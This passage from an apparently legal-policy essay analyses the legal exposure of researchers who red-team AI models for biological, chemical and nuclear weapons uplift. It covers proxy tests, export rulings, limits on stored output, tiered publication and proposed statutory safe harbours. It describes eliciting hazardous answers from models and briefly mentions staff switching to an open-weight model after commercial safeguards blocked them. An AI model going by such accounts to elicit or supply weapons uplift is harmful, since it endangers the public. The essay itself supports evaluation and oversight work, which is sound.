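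Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, object to proxies for a different reason. Models learn from published material, and what has been published differs from one microbe to another. There is generally less public guidance on laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen than with a common one, but there may be more history of its use as a weapon. A model's answers about the real agent could therefore be worse or better than its answers about the stand-in. This is a good objection to proxy questions about particular organisms, but a weaker one to proxies for manual skill, since keeping cells alive takes much the same technique whatever the experimenter does with them later.

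One reasonable approach is to score how closely a harmless proxy task resembles the hazardous task it replaces. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) works through an example in which a harmless protein-making task scores 0.78 for similarity to a plan for acquiring dual-use materials. A formula then converts that score into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The 88% is not a finding, because the formula's parameters are assumed for illustration. The same parameters would give even a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance of being valid.

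Making a harmless proxy protocol more similar to the dangerous one makes the evaluation more informative, but it also makes the proxy more likely to contain information that the law controls.

Direct testing on paper cannot show whether people could carry out their plans. The 527 participants in Amazon's study planned real kinds of attack, but nobody could carry the plans out, so Gupta and colleagues relied on experts' estimates of whether they would work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small paper-only trial on reconstructing a dangerous virus and acknowledges that the trial could not measure laboratory skill or access to equipment. It still concludes that neither of the two models it compared gives novices material help, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample with a significant outlier.

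A sensible compromise for most outside groups is to use a proxy for anything physical and to ask a small set of direct questions about whatever the proxy cannot measure. The direct questions then need most of the precautions.

### Staff, location and permission

The choice of staff mainly affects export liability, because showing a controlled file to a foreign colleague can be a deemed export. A rule of hiring only American citizens is too strict, because the export rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum much as they treat citizens, and US law restricts employers from discriminating by citizenship or national origin. Limiting access to particular files is safer than limiting who gets hired, though it may prevent the person best qualified to grade an answer from reading it.

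Location determines which country's law applies. If a test is run in London, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 applies to everyone who handles the files there, and storing files on a server abroad can count as an export. The best location for asking a model direct nuclear questions is a government facility with cleared staff, but few evaluators can arrange that.

Written permission from the developer should name the models and the kinds of questions allowed. It should also cover storing outputs, sharing them with outside graders and publishing the findings, which evaluators often forget to ask about. Permission reduces the risk of a lawsuit or a hacking charge, but developers may ask in return to delay publication or to have control over the findings.

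Permission from a review board is evidence of a research purpose. An ethics board approved Hong and colleagues' trial, and a separate advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the funders had a representative on the advisory board, so it was not wholly independent, but it still gave the researchers a judgment other than their own. A small group could ask two or three outside specialists to do the same job, though their approval would not be a defence in itself.

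### Asking for a ruling

An evaluator who is unsure whether information needs an export licence can ask the government. If the information might be military, she should start with the State Department. eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction* explains how to resolve doubt about whether the US Munitions List covers something, and eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* directs applicants to Form DS-4076. Requests can cover technical data as well as physical goods.

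| Request | What she learns | What the answer binds |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity-jurisdiction request to the State Department | Whether the ITAR cover the information | It settles which agency is responsible, until the list changes or a later determination replaces it |
| Classification request to the Commerce Department | Which category of the EAR the information falls into | It gives Commerce's classification, but does not settle whether the State Department is responsible instead |
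| Advisory opinion from the Commerce Department | Whether a particular release or activity needs a licence, or would probably get one | It does not oblige Commerce to issue a licence, or settle whether the State Department is responsible |
| Advisory opinion from the State Department | How the department reads the ITAR, or whether it would probably approve a release | It neither authorises an export nor obliges the department to approve one |

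A jurisdiction ruling is not permission to export, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commodity Jurisdiction*. The evaluator's good purpose is unlikely to change the ruling because, according to the copy of the ITAR on CustomsMobile, the intended use after export does not by itself decide whether the rules apply.

A group that goes to Commerce first could receive a favourable classification and still need the State Department's authorisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) clarified that nobody may rely on Commerce's answers as a government ruling that an item falls under the EAR rather than another agency's rules.

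Once jurisdiction is clear, Commerce is supposed to issue a classification within 14 calendar days of receiving the request and an advisory opinion within 30. An advisory opinion can also cover an activity, so an evaluator could ask whether her test counts as a service that "may assist or benefit" weapons work. She has to use the formal procedure, because an official's informal reply does not count as a formal answer.

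The researcher doesn't know in advance what the model will say. One solution is for people who may lawfully see the results to run a short pilot, after which she submits a typical transcript for a ruling. The ruling will cover that transcript and perhaps others like it, but a more detailed answer from the model could need a new request.

A favourable answer from Commerce or State would make a wilful breach hard to prove. It might also support a defence of reliance on an official's statement, if the researcher had disclosed all the relevant facts. An unfavourable answer puts her on notice, so continuing would look wilful. The editors of *The Progressive* had a similar experience when they asked the Energy Department to check their article. Neither Commerce nor State can rule on Restricted Data, the criminal weapons statutes or British law.

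### Recording the purpose and keeping less

A written purpose is much more persuasive if it predates the results. Hong and colleagues registered their trial publicly before participants began, and registered their detailed analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. After the study ended, but before they knew the group assignments, they lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus, and they disclosed the change. An evaluator can revise her plan too, as long as the record shows when and why.

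This record helps the researcher show a research purpose under the weapons statutes and an excuse under section 58. It gives her somewhat less flexibility, because a result she did not plan for counts as exploratory. It can also hurt her if she ignores it, since a prosecutor would compare what she did with what she said she would do.

The plan should say when the researcher will stop. She might stop once she has enough answers for the statistical test, or once it is clear that a model will provide a certain kind of help. She should also stop if an answer looks like secret nuclear design information or military technical data, then lock the file and call a lawyer. Asking the model to elaborate, or asking a colleague whether the answer is right, would make the problem worse.

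Keeping fewer hazardous outputs reduces liability for possession in the UK and the damage from a leak in any country. A multiple-choice test leaves no recipe to store if the model answers with only a letter. But Ackerman and colleagues consider multiple-choice tests insufficient for a robust assessment, and their own long-form test produced 942 answers for experts to grade. An evaluator who needs full answers can grade them promptly, keep the scores, and delete the text on a fixed date. After that, other researchers cannot re-grade the answers, and the evaluator cannot recheck a disputed score.

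Destroying files to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, even if the investigation has not yet begun. A researcher who plans to delete transcripts therefore has to set the deletion schedule before any investigation arises, and suspend it if she learns of an inquiry or a likely lawsuit. She should also keep licences and export records after deleting the transcripts, because both export regimes generally require people to keep such records for five years.

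Researchers can best control access to the model's outputs by keeping them in one restricted store, listing who may read them and logging who opens what. This reduces the risk of an unlicensed release and makes a charge of recklessness harder to sustain. But grading quality falls if too few people can read the outputs. A small group could not easily copy the approach of Gupta and colleagues, who had at least four experts score each plan and added another when scores differed widely.

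### Publishing in tiers

An evaluator can publish part of their work and withhold the rest, as Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues did with *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). Companies that make DNA to order use software to spot dangerous sequences. The researchers used AI tools to redesign known harmful proteins on a computer, and found that the software missed many of the new versions. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to keep the original protein's function.

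The published paper describes the problem and the fix. The researchers gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that controls access to them. It asks applicants who they are and why they want the material, and it puts more hazardous material in more restricted tiers. Other scientists can therefore still check the work, which they could not do if the researchers had deleted the details.

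Tiered access reduces the chance that a recipient means harm, and is evidence that the evaluator took care. The evaluator may still need an export licence, even to share material with an approved recipient. Tiered access also costs money and gives the gatekeeper power over who can challenge the findings, so a small evaluator may be better off asking an existing body to hold her material.

A researcher may have to withhold more than the transcripts. Ackerman and colleagues did not name the open model they tested, because it refused so few questions that naming it might have led attackers to it. The omission was reasonable, but without the name readers could not avoid the model or press its developer to fix it.

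### Signs of a badly planned evaluation

File dates are often the easiest thing to check. A statement of purpose written after the transcripts looks like an excuse, even when it is true. The level of detail an evaluator asks for can be just as revealing. If she set out to learn whether a model refuses, and it answered, that purpose does not explain why she then asked twelve follow-up questions about quantities and equipment.

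When copies are uncontrolled, nobody can say later who had the material. Such copies often come from email attachments, personal laptops and automatic backups. A test with no stopping rule tends to keep growing, and the group may end up holding far more material than it can justify. These faults are not necessarily crimes, but each gives a prosecutor a reason to doubt an innocent explanation.

### The non-profit plans again

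Suppose the hypothetical non-profit repeats its study, this time to test whether the open-weight model gives novices more detailed chemical and biological help than the closed model does. It still uses 200 questions, but 160 are now proxies and only 40 are direct. The proxies include all the nuclear questions, which use textbook physics. The two models again produce 400 transcripts, 80 of which answer direct questions.

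The British and South African colleagues write proxy questions and analyse the scores. The four Americans run the direct questions, and only they can open those 80 transcripts. If a foreign colleague needs to read ten of them for the analysis, an export specialist checks those ten first. At three hours each, that takes 30 hours, compared with 240 hours for all 80. The group applies the same access limits and specialist check to any proxy answer that turns out to contain weapons information.

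The group then revises its contract with the closed model's developer, which agrees to storage and publication and names a recipient who may lawfully receive controlled files. After a small pilot, the group sends one doubtful transcript to the State Department and waits for the ruling before it sends anything similar to the developer. Two outside specialists review a dated plan that forbids follow-up questions once a model has given a usable answer. The plan also requires the group to delete the full text 90 days after publication, unless it has a legal duty to keep it. The group publishes total scores, describes its method, and asks an established biosecurity body to hold the direct questions.

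The new study provides less information than the old one. It cannot show whether either model would help design a nuclear weapon, and its proxy results need to be explained cautiously. Forty direct questions may be too few to reveal a small difference between the models.

Some legal risks remain. A model can output controlled information in reply to a harmless question, and the group won't know until someone has read it. The specialist may misclassify a file, and a civil export penalty does not require a guilty state of mind. Section 58 still applies to the British colleague wherever she works, so she has to stay away from the direct transcripts even if an export licence would let her read them. The new plan also does not address any unlicensed releases in the first study.

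## Three ways to write protection into law

Even an evaluator who plans carefully faces some legal risks that only a legislature or an agency can remove, such as a civil penalty for an honest export mistake. Lawmakers could exempt anyone who acts for a research purpose, authorise named evaluators in advance, or narrow the offences to punish only people who intend to cause or assist harm. The UK Parliament used all three methods in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* for sexual offences, but not for weapons.

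### The case for changing nothing

Honest evaluators may already have enough protection. The main American weapons offences and section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act all leave some room for genuine research. Prosecutors have little reason to charge someone who reports a dangerous answer to the company that can fix it. The state measures reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* also create no new offence for researchers.

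New protection could also leave some people worse off. If Congress exempted approved AI evaluators from § 175, a prosecutor might argue that evaluators without approval had lost the research protection that everyone has now. Someone planning an attack could use the exemption to explain away her chat logs. A statute drafted this year would also have to define "model" and "evaluation" for systems that may be quite different in three years.

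This argument works well for the biological and chemical offences, because a group that holds only text has probably not committed them. It is much weaker for export controls, which mostly apply regardless of purpose and allow civil penalties without fault.

Prosecutors also exercise their good judgment only after an investigation has begun. In 2004 federal agents investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who used harmless bacteria in exhibitions, as a possible bioterrorist. A grand jury brought no weapons charge, but it indicted him for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge did not dismiss that case until 2008. In 2003 a jury convicted Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, even though his research was genuine. Most of the counts concerned money, but he was also convicted of sending plague samples to Tanzania without an export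 licence.

Guidance could ease the export problem without legislation, and Bloomfield and colleagues put it first. They want the export agencies to confirm that genuine evaluations serve national security and to guarantee response times for licence requests. That would help a lot, but an evaluator would still have to wait for an answer before her foreign colleague could open the file.

### An exemption for anyone doing research

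Under a research exemption, an evaluator can run a test without asking permission, and if she is charged, she relies on her research purpose as a defense. Section 175 and section 58 already work roughly this way for the subjects they cover, so a general exemption would mostly matter for laws without such wording.

The researchers who proposed a safe harbour in 2024 have argued hardest for open protection. In their policy brief for Stanford HAI, they call a safe harbour for good-faith research a top priority for policymakers because it would increase the scale, diversity and independence of evaluations. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed their open letter in March 2024, but the letter was mainly about account bans and company lawsuits, so the signatories did not necessarily support an exemption from weapons offences. Part of the reasoning still applies to such an exemption. The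 brief describes thousands of highly specialised experts around the world who could help test AI systems, and no agency could list them all in advance. A toxicologist who has never heard of AI evaluation may be the first to notice that a new model gives dangerously detailed answers about her subject, and an exemption would cover her immediately.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains two examples of this approach. Section 72 creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child-abuse images, but gives a defence to anyone who proves they acted for "the prevention, detection or investigation of crime" in any part of the world. Section 104 bans possessing pornographic images of strangulation, with a defence for anyone who proves a "legitimate reason" for having them. According to the law firm PCB Byrne's guide, *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), the ban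 on strangulation images applies from 6 November 2026. The image-generator offence was not yet in force in August.

Neither defence would give an evaluator much certainty. A safety test plausibly counts as preventing crime, but no court has ruled on that, and "legitimate reason" leaves the jury to decide nearly everything. The crime-prevention defence also covers only the charge about the tool, not the other offences that apply to any images the tool produces during the test. Both defences require the defendant to "prove" her purpose, which on its face is a heavier burden than section 58 imposes.

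The main objection to a research exemption is that criminals would use it as a pretext. In a laboratory, the quantity of material or the lack of safety equipment may show that a claim of research is false, but an honest evaluator and an attacker may type the same question into a chatbot and save the same answer.

Supporters can answer that juries already judge purpose from the surrounding evidence. An evaluator can produce records from the time of the test, but an attacker who invents a research project after her arrest will probably have none. The exemption would not make a model more likely to answer her, and she could still face charges of attempt or conspiracy if she had started to prepare an attack.

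That is a good answer for trials but a weaker one for policing. A separate penalty for possessing the instructions is unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit mass murder, so the offence is useful mainly because it lets police step in before they can prove a plot. A broad exemption would make some of those early arrests harder. How much that matters depends on how often police find the instructions before they find anything else, and there is little public evidence on that.

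### Drug researchers and the Attorney General's letter

American drug researchers can get stronger legal protection than any AI evaluator now has. Under 21 U.S.C. § 872(e), the Attorney General may authorise researchers to possess, distribute and dispense controlled substances. Authorised researchers are exempt from state and federal prosecution for activities the authorisation covers.

eCFR's *Administrative Functions, Practices, and Procedures* sets out how this works. The Attorney General has delegated the power to the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A researcher first registers with the DEA to study controlled substances. She can then petition for the exemption, describing her qualifications, protocol, location and funding, and the risks to her research subjects and to society. She also has to explain why the project needs an exemption at all. The DEA may refuse, but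 if it agrees, it sends her a letter that states the scope of the exemption and any limits on it.

If the DEA suspends or revokes a researcher's registration, the exemption ends, but she remains permanently protected for what she did while it was in force. An AI evaluator would want the same provision, since a new administration might take a different view of her work.

The letter probably helps researchers most against state and local prosecutors, because registration already makes the research lawful under federal drug law. AI evaluators have nothing comparable. California has its own drug exemption. Section 11604 of its health code, which the California Attorney General reproduces, lets the Attorney General exempt researchers from state prosecution with the approval of a Research Advisory Panel, so a prosecutor does not decide alone.

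Congress could copy § 872(e) for AI evaluation, but it would need to list the protected acts carefully. The drug exemption covers possessing, distributing and dispensing, and does not mention manufacturing. An AI exemption would have a similar gap if it covered storing and sharing transcripts but not obtaining them. The Attorney General's letter would also leave other agencies' rules in force. Unless Congress authorized one office to grant all the necessary permissions, an evaluator might need separate permission from the Justice, Commerce, State and Energy Departments.

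### Registration for dangerous pathogens

The United States also licenses research on select agents. In 2002, Congress extended registration to laboratories that merely possess these agents, after someone had mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. A laboratory registers with the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture, names an official responsible for compliance, and submits safety and security plans. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Under the health department's regulations (42 CFR Part 73), registrations and individual approvals last at most three years.

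The registration system has a clear advantage over a research exemption, because inspectors can check the freezer and the locks before anything dangerous arrives. Registration protects a scientist from a charge of unregistered possession of a select agent, but a registered scientist who grows the agent for use as a weapon still violates § 175.

This approach depends on a list of materials, which suits a laboratory that knows which microbe it is ordering. It is hard to transfer to chatbots because an evaluator does not know what a model will return. A licence for AI testing would have to describe an activity instead, such as questioning a named group of models about toxins and storing the answers in a particular place.

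Screening also gives limited protection against insiders. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory who was authorised to work with anthrax. He died before trial, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

### Britain's defence for testing AI models

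The closest precedent for AI evaluation is in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. They only give the Secretary of State a power to create a testing defence by regulations, though people often describe them as the defence itself. No such regulations are publicly known as of October 2026. Until they exist, a developer or charity that generates child-abuse images to test a model has no defence under these sections.

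The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains why ministers wanted the power. It says the law either blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce child-abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore could not check whether their safeguards worked. This is evidence for changing the law where an offence leaves no workable room for testing, but weaker evidence for changing statutes that already protect research.

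Under section 111, the defence would be available only to people the Secretary of State has authorised. It would cover activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether technology can create prohibited material or was made or adapted to do so. Unlike a list of materials, this wording doesn't require the tester to predict what the model will produce. "In connection with" should also cover much of what happens afterwards, such as storing and reporting the results.

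The government changed its plan during the bill's passage in a way that should speed up approvals. An earlier version would have required the regulations to name each outside tester. Under the final version, Parliament has to approve the regulations, but the Secretary of State can then authorise testers administratively. The regulations may set conditions and fees, and allow authorisations to be suspended or withdrawn. They may also create an offence, punishable only by a fine, for testers who break the conditions. This offence seems sensible, because without it the government might have to either ignore a breach or prosecute the tester for a serious sexual offence.

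The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that gets child-abuse images removed from the internet, as examples of bodies the government could authorise. The IWF's chief executive welcomed the plan. Ministers also promised an expert group to help design safeguards against leaks and support testers' wellbeing.

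According to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but argued that testing should be mandatory, not just permitted. Her point is fair, since a defence doesn't make a reluctant developer test. But a duty to test without a defence would be worse than a defence alone, because it would require companies to do something that could be a crime.

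Ministers might be able to use the same power for weapons. The offences on the section 112 list all concern obscene, indecent or intimate material, but one of them is possessing a manual on abusing children, so the mechanism can cover written instructions as well as pictures. The Secretary of State can also change the list by regulations, and the wording of that power does not expressly rule out adding section 58 of the Terrorism Act.

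Using the power this way would still be a risky shortcut, because the UK government justified it as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images, and British courts expect ministers to use a power for the purpose Parliament had in mind. A short new Act would be safer, and it could include a separate list of weapons offences.

### The proposed export exceptions

Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Law Reform Institute, propose something between a licence and a general exemption. They want the Commerce Department to create a licence exception under the EAR and the State Department to create a parallel exemption under the ITAR. Approved organisations could then run biosecurity tests with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. The agencies could do this by changing their own regulations, without new legislation from Congress.

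They suggest several conditions:

- The foreign specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
- The organisation has biosecurity procedures and screens its staff.
- It keeps records of its evaluations for the government to review.
- Periodic audits check whether it is following the rules.

The exceptions would also cover mitigation, the work of fixing what a test finds. Engineers often need to see the dangerous answer to block it. Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear testing too, since evaluators usually run those tests at the same time.

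The best argument for this plan is that it saves time. If each approval takes a month, a group that tests four models a year would spend four months waiting for separate approvals, but with a standing approval it would wait only once. Existing multi-year licences already save some of this time, but only for the people they name. An exception could let a group bring in a new expert from an eligible country within days.

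The invented non-profit's British colleague would probably qualify, because the United Kingdom is a close ally and belongs to the Australia Group. The South African colleague might still need an individual licence, because Bloomfield and colleagues do not define "low-risk". Nationality is also a crude measure of risk, since a South African who has worked in American biosecurity for ten years may be a safer recipient than a British stranger. The agencies could address this by letting an organisation request individual clearance for someone from a country that is not on the list.

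The record-keeping condition has a drawback that the proposal does not discuss. An auditor can't check whether a transcript contained controlled information if the group has deleted it, but keeping hundreds of hazardous transcripts for years increases the damage from a leak. A British staff member who kept copies could also be liable under section 58. A better rule might let an evaluator deposit the full text with the agency or an approved archive and keep only the scores and access logs.

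Even a generous exception would not cover Restricted Data or answer a criminal weapons charge.

### Who gets approved

Any system of advance permission gives power to whoever grants it. Disclose.io sees recent American AI policy tilting towards institutions, and points out that independent researchers have no institution behind them. Its *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* cites a New York bill that would make large developers hire outside verifiers, whom the state would accredit from 2029. Another example is the early access that NIST's draft guidance suggests for "verified organizations".

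Its evidence for a trend is weak, as it partly acknowledges. The New York bill is about checking developers' compliance, not about who may use a model. The worry about authorisation schemes is still reasonable. When the UK government announced its testing defence, it gave developers and an established charity as examples. Fees and audits are also a heavier burden for six people than for a company with a compliance department.

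Large organisations may also be unable to get approval quickly enough. According to disclose.io, when Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the July 2026 intrusion with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines. These were company filters, not legal rules, but a licensing office that took a month to reply would not have helped them either.

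Another danger is that the government or a developer will favour friendly evaluators. A group that embarrasses either of them could have its approval suspended. Section 111 of the British Act allows suspension and does not mention an appeal, though the regulations could add one and a court could review an unlawful decision.

Very few people need to see working weapons instructions, and an organisation with locked storage and someone to hold accountable is less likely to leak them. But a licensing office can check need, storage and accountability directly, without relying on affiliation. The eCFR's list of what a drug researcher must put in her petition includes her qualifications and protocol but not a university post. Disclose.io asks developers to define "vetted" in writing so that someone without an institution can qualify, and it makes sense to ask governments to do the same. An independent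 researcher could also work in an approved group's secure facility, which would give her a legal place to run the test without setting up her own.

### Leaving the most sensitive tests to government

For some information, the approved list might contain only government staff and cleared contractors. American nuclear specialists tested Anthropic's models under such an arrangement, which requires no change to the Atomic Energy Act.

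Officials may need legal protection too. The UK government notes that its testing power lets the Secretary of State authorise staff in the Home Office or another department. A short clause exempting the AI Security Institute and its contractors from section 58 would settle their legal position with little downside.

The drawback of government-only testing is that outsiders cannot check the results. Stanford HAI's brief criticizes developers for advertising their models' safety based on internal tests that nobody else can validate. Secret government tests would give the public a second opinion, but the public would have to take that on trust too. A government that is buying a model for its army or promoting it abroad may not judge it neutrally. Testing capacity could also run short if several companies released models in the same month.

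These drawbacks seem worth accepting for nuclear weapon design, because an independent evaluator often can't tell whether a model's answer is secret. They are harder to justify for biology, because much of the expertise is in universities and no law makes biological information secret from the moment it is created. A government laboratory could still publish its method and a general conclusion, and let outside scientists with security clearances repeat some of the tests.

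### Punishing only harmful intent

Lawmakers could also narrow the offence itself by requiring intent to cause or assist harm. An honest evaluator would then commit no crime, and she would not need approval or have to persuade anyone that her work counts as research. Journalists and curious students would get the same protection.

This option has no obvious proponent in the debate over AI testing, but it has supporters in the older debate over speech. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, Justice Breyer wanted to read a similar requirement into the terrorism law, at least for teaching and advocacy. Congress adopted a version of it for weapons information in § 842(p). Parliament did so in 2026 for a new offence aimed at people who moderate or run online services, which applies only if they act "with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse", according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing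 Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

Critics would say that an intent requirement lets dangerous people go free. Under section 58, the prisoner G's claim that he had drawn up bomb plans only to annoy the prison staff was no defence. Under an intent test, prosecutors would have had to disprove that claim. They might have succeeded, since juries routinely infer intent from conduct, but the case would have been harder.

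A requirement of pure intent would also miss someone who sells a nerve agent recipe only for the money, knowing that the buyer is planning an attack. Section 842(p) covers this seller because knowledge of the recipient's plan is enough for liability. That addition burdens honest evaluators very little, because they do not send transcripts to people they know are planning attacks.

Carelessness is a more serious gap. An intent-only law would not punish an evaluator who carelessly left working instructions on a public server, even if someone died as a result. Legislators could keep a separate offence of recklessly disclosing such material, as the UK does for information about nuclear security.

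An intent requirement would be a poor fit for export controls. Most companies that ship controlled goods without a licence want to make a sale and don't mean any harm, so requiring proof of harmful intent would excuse most of the conduct the controls are meant to stop. It would also be a poor fit for select agent rules, because the government wants to know who holds a pathogen regardless of what they intend to do with it.

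### Choosing a form for each law

| Form | Certainty before the test | Speed | Openness | Resistance to pretext | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Fairly good for biological and chemical text, poor for exports | No wait, except for licences | Open to anyone who can bear the risk | Same as now | Legal advice for each evaluator |
| Research exemption | Moderate, because a jury may have to judge the purpose | No wait once the law is in force | Open to anyone with a research purpose | Weak unless courts look for evidence from before the test | Low for government, but an evaluator may have to defend herself at trial |
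| Advance authorisation | High within the terms of the approval | Slow at first, then fast if the approval is a standing one | Depends on who can qualify | Strong against strangers, weaker against insiders | Staff, screening and audits, and perhaps fees |
| Intent to harm | High for anyone without a harmful aim | No wait once the law is in force | Open to everyone | Moderate, because prosecutors must disprove an innocent story | Little for evaluators, but police lose some early arrests |

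No single form is best on every criterion, and a legislature can combine them. An intent requirement that can also be met by knowledge of a recipient's plan suits offences of possessing or sharing information. It would make the most difference in the UK, because the American law on sharing weapons information already works this way. Standing approval suits export controls, which depend on the government knowing who receives what. Nuclear design information can stay with government testers. The existing American offences on biological and chemical materials probably need no change for text-only work.

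Where a research exemption and an authorisation scheme cover the same offence, their effect depends on whether researchers need approval to be protected. Requiring approval would hurt independent researchers most. If it is optional, an approved evaluator knows in advance that she is protected, and one without approval can still try to prove that her research was genuine. The statute would need to state that failing to seek approval is not evidence of a bad purpose, because prosecutors would otherwise soon use it that way.

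## Drafting the clause and testing it on hard cases

A statute that offers both an open research defence and optional advance approval has to say whom it protects, for which acts, and what they must do in return. The clause below is an invented example, written as US federal law, and it begins:

> *A person does not commit a listed offence, or owe a civil penalty under a listed law, by doing a protected act in an evaluation that meets the conditions of this section.*

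Congress would attach a list of the laws the clause covers. The list would have to include the two export control regimes. It might also include the biological and chemical weapons offences to reassure researchers, although text alone probably does not violate those. A British version would list section 58 of the Terrorism Act. An agency, here called the Office, would receive reports and approve evaluators who want certainty in advance.

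### People, acts and purpose

> *This section protects anyone who carries out, commissions, grades or hosts an evaluation of an AI model, and any developer or public body that receives the results. The protected acts are asking the model for information; receiving, storing, grading, reporting and deleting what it returns; and sharing it with another protected person.*

The word "anyone" in the clause includes a retired chemist working independently. If the clause instead said "an employee of an accredited research institution", a court could check the condition quickly, but the chemist and most small non-profits would lose their protection. "A person whom the Office has approved" would give the most certainty but would turn the defence into a licence. Like an earlier proposal for social media research that Longpre and colleagues draw on, the clause bases protection on how researchers behave,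 not on who they are.

The clause lists the protected acts because "testing an AI model" would be too narrow. A prosecutor could argue that the testing ended with the last question and didn't include the month of storage afterwards. The British phrase "in connection with" would avoid that problem, but it might also cover giving the files to a journalist as background. That makes it safer than the list for evaluators but riskier for everyone else.

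> *The evaluator's main purpose must be to measure or reduce the risk that an AI model will help someone cause serious harm.*

A contractor who also wants to be paid, or an academic who also hopes for promotion, could fail a "sole purpose" test. If the clause required only "a purpose", someone who sells recipes could pass by taking a few notes on the model's behaviour.

Longpre and colleagues extend the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research from security flaws to any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. That definition works well in a company's own promise, but in a criminal statute it would let the company change the scope of the law by editing its usage policy. The clause therefore refers to serious harm instead.

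### Conditions that someone else can check

A drafter might be tempted to add "in good faith" and stop there. The phrase describes a state of mind, so somebody has to decide whether the evaluator had it, and she cannot know in advance what they will decide. Longpre and colleagues object to policies that leave the decision to the company's sole discretion. They would make protection depend on duties that others can check after the event:

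- The researcher tests only systems that are in scope.
- She reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period.
- She does not violate privacy, disrupt systems, destroy data or harm users' experience.
- She does not deliberately touch other people's data, and if a flaw exposes some, she stops, reports it and deletes every copy.

Most of these duties leave evidence, such as server logs or a dated email. HackerOne adds that research done for extortion is not in good faith, and advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they begin.

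These duties come from ordinary software security, and two of them, immediate deletion and temporary confidentiality, work badly for hazardous output. Evaluators cannot grade output that they have to delete immediately. The confidentiality period, usually 90 days, gives the company time to fix the flaw, after which the details are much less useful to an attacker. But a working recipe for a toxin is just as dangerous after the model is fixed. A statute therefore needs separate rules for the finding that a model is flawed and for the hazardous output itself.

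The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice under the EU AI Act, comes closer to what a statute needs. Developers that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who meet five conditions. The evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, intentionally misuse confidential user data, or intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. They must not use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

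The deadline helps evaluators because a developer cannot bury a finding by asking for more time. The public safety condition protects them less, since a hostile developer could argue that eliciting a weapons recipe itself poses a significant risk. The promise also binds only the developer, so a prosecutor could still bring charges.

The illustrative clause uses these conditions:

> *Before the test, the evaluator must write down the question that it is meant to answer. A person who comes across hazardous output by accident has seven days to write down what happened. The evaluator must not elicit or keep more hazardous output than a reasonable evaluator would think the question needs. She must store it where only named people can open it, record who does, and set a date for deleting it. She must tell the Office about any theft or leak within three days of discovering it.*

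If the clause allowed only "strictly necessary" output, a prosecutor could nearly always point to a proxy task or a smaller sample that would have been enough. If it allowed whatever the evaluator "honestly believed" she needed, it would protect someone who sincerely thought she needed 5,000 recipes. The word "reasonable" leaves some doubt, but the jury can measure the output against the written question.

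The UK government left the conditions of its image-testing defence to later regulations because the conditions are likely to be technical and AI changes quickly. To avoid waiting for regulations, Congress could put minimum conditions in the statute and treat an evaluator who follows the Office's latest security standard as compliant. The hypothetical non-profit's first study would not meet even the minimum conditions, because the group gave everyone in its office all 40 files and kept no log.

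> *The evaluator must report hazardous output to the developer within 14 days of grading it, or to the Office if no developer can act on it. If the recipient may not lawfully receive the text, she must describe it instead. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. She may publish her findings, but not output that would give practical help in making or using a weapon.*

Without the sentence about description, the clause could require a report that breaks export law. The sentence about admissions follows the European Commission's code, which gives developers the same assurance when they report serious incidents.

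Making publication depend on the developer's consent, as some drafters would, would give a company a veto over criticism of its product. Omitting publication from the clause also causes problems. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who had no guidance on what to release and sometimes shared their findings only with close contacts, so the people who could have used a warning never saw it.

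### Exclusions, proof and other laws

> *This section does not cover making or handling a dangerous material, sharing Restricted Data, giving hazardous output to someone whom the person knows or suspects will misuse it, or demanding anything in return for silence. It covers a release of export-controlled information to a foreign national only if the Office approved the evaluator, and that class of recipient, in advance.*

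The last sentence preserves the purpose of export controls, so the non-profit's South African colleague still could not open a controlled file until the Office approved the group.

A drafter could also exclude public information from the offence itself. Connecticut's 2026 online safety law defines catastrophic risk to exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Similar wording in a weapons offence would help an evaluator whose model had paraphrased a textbook, though she might have to find the textbook to show this. It would give her little protection if the model had usefully combined scattered facts, which is what worried the judge in the hydrogen bomb case.

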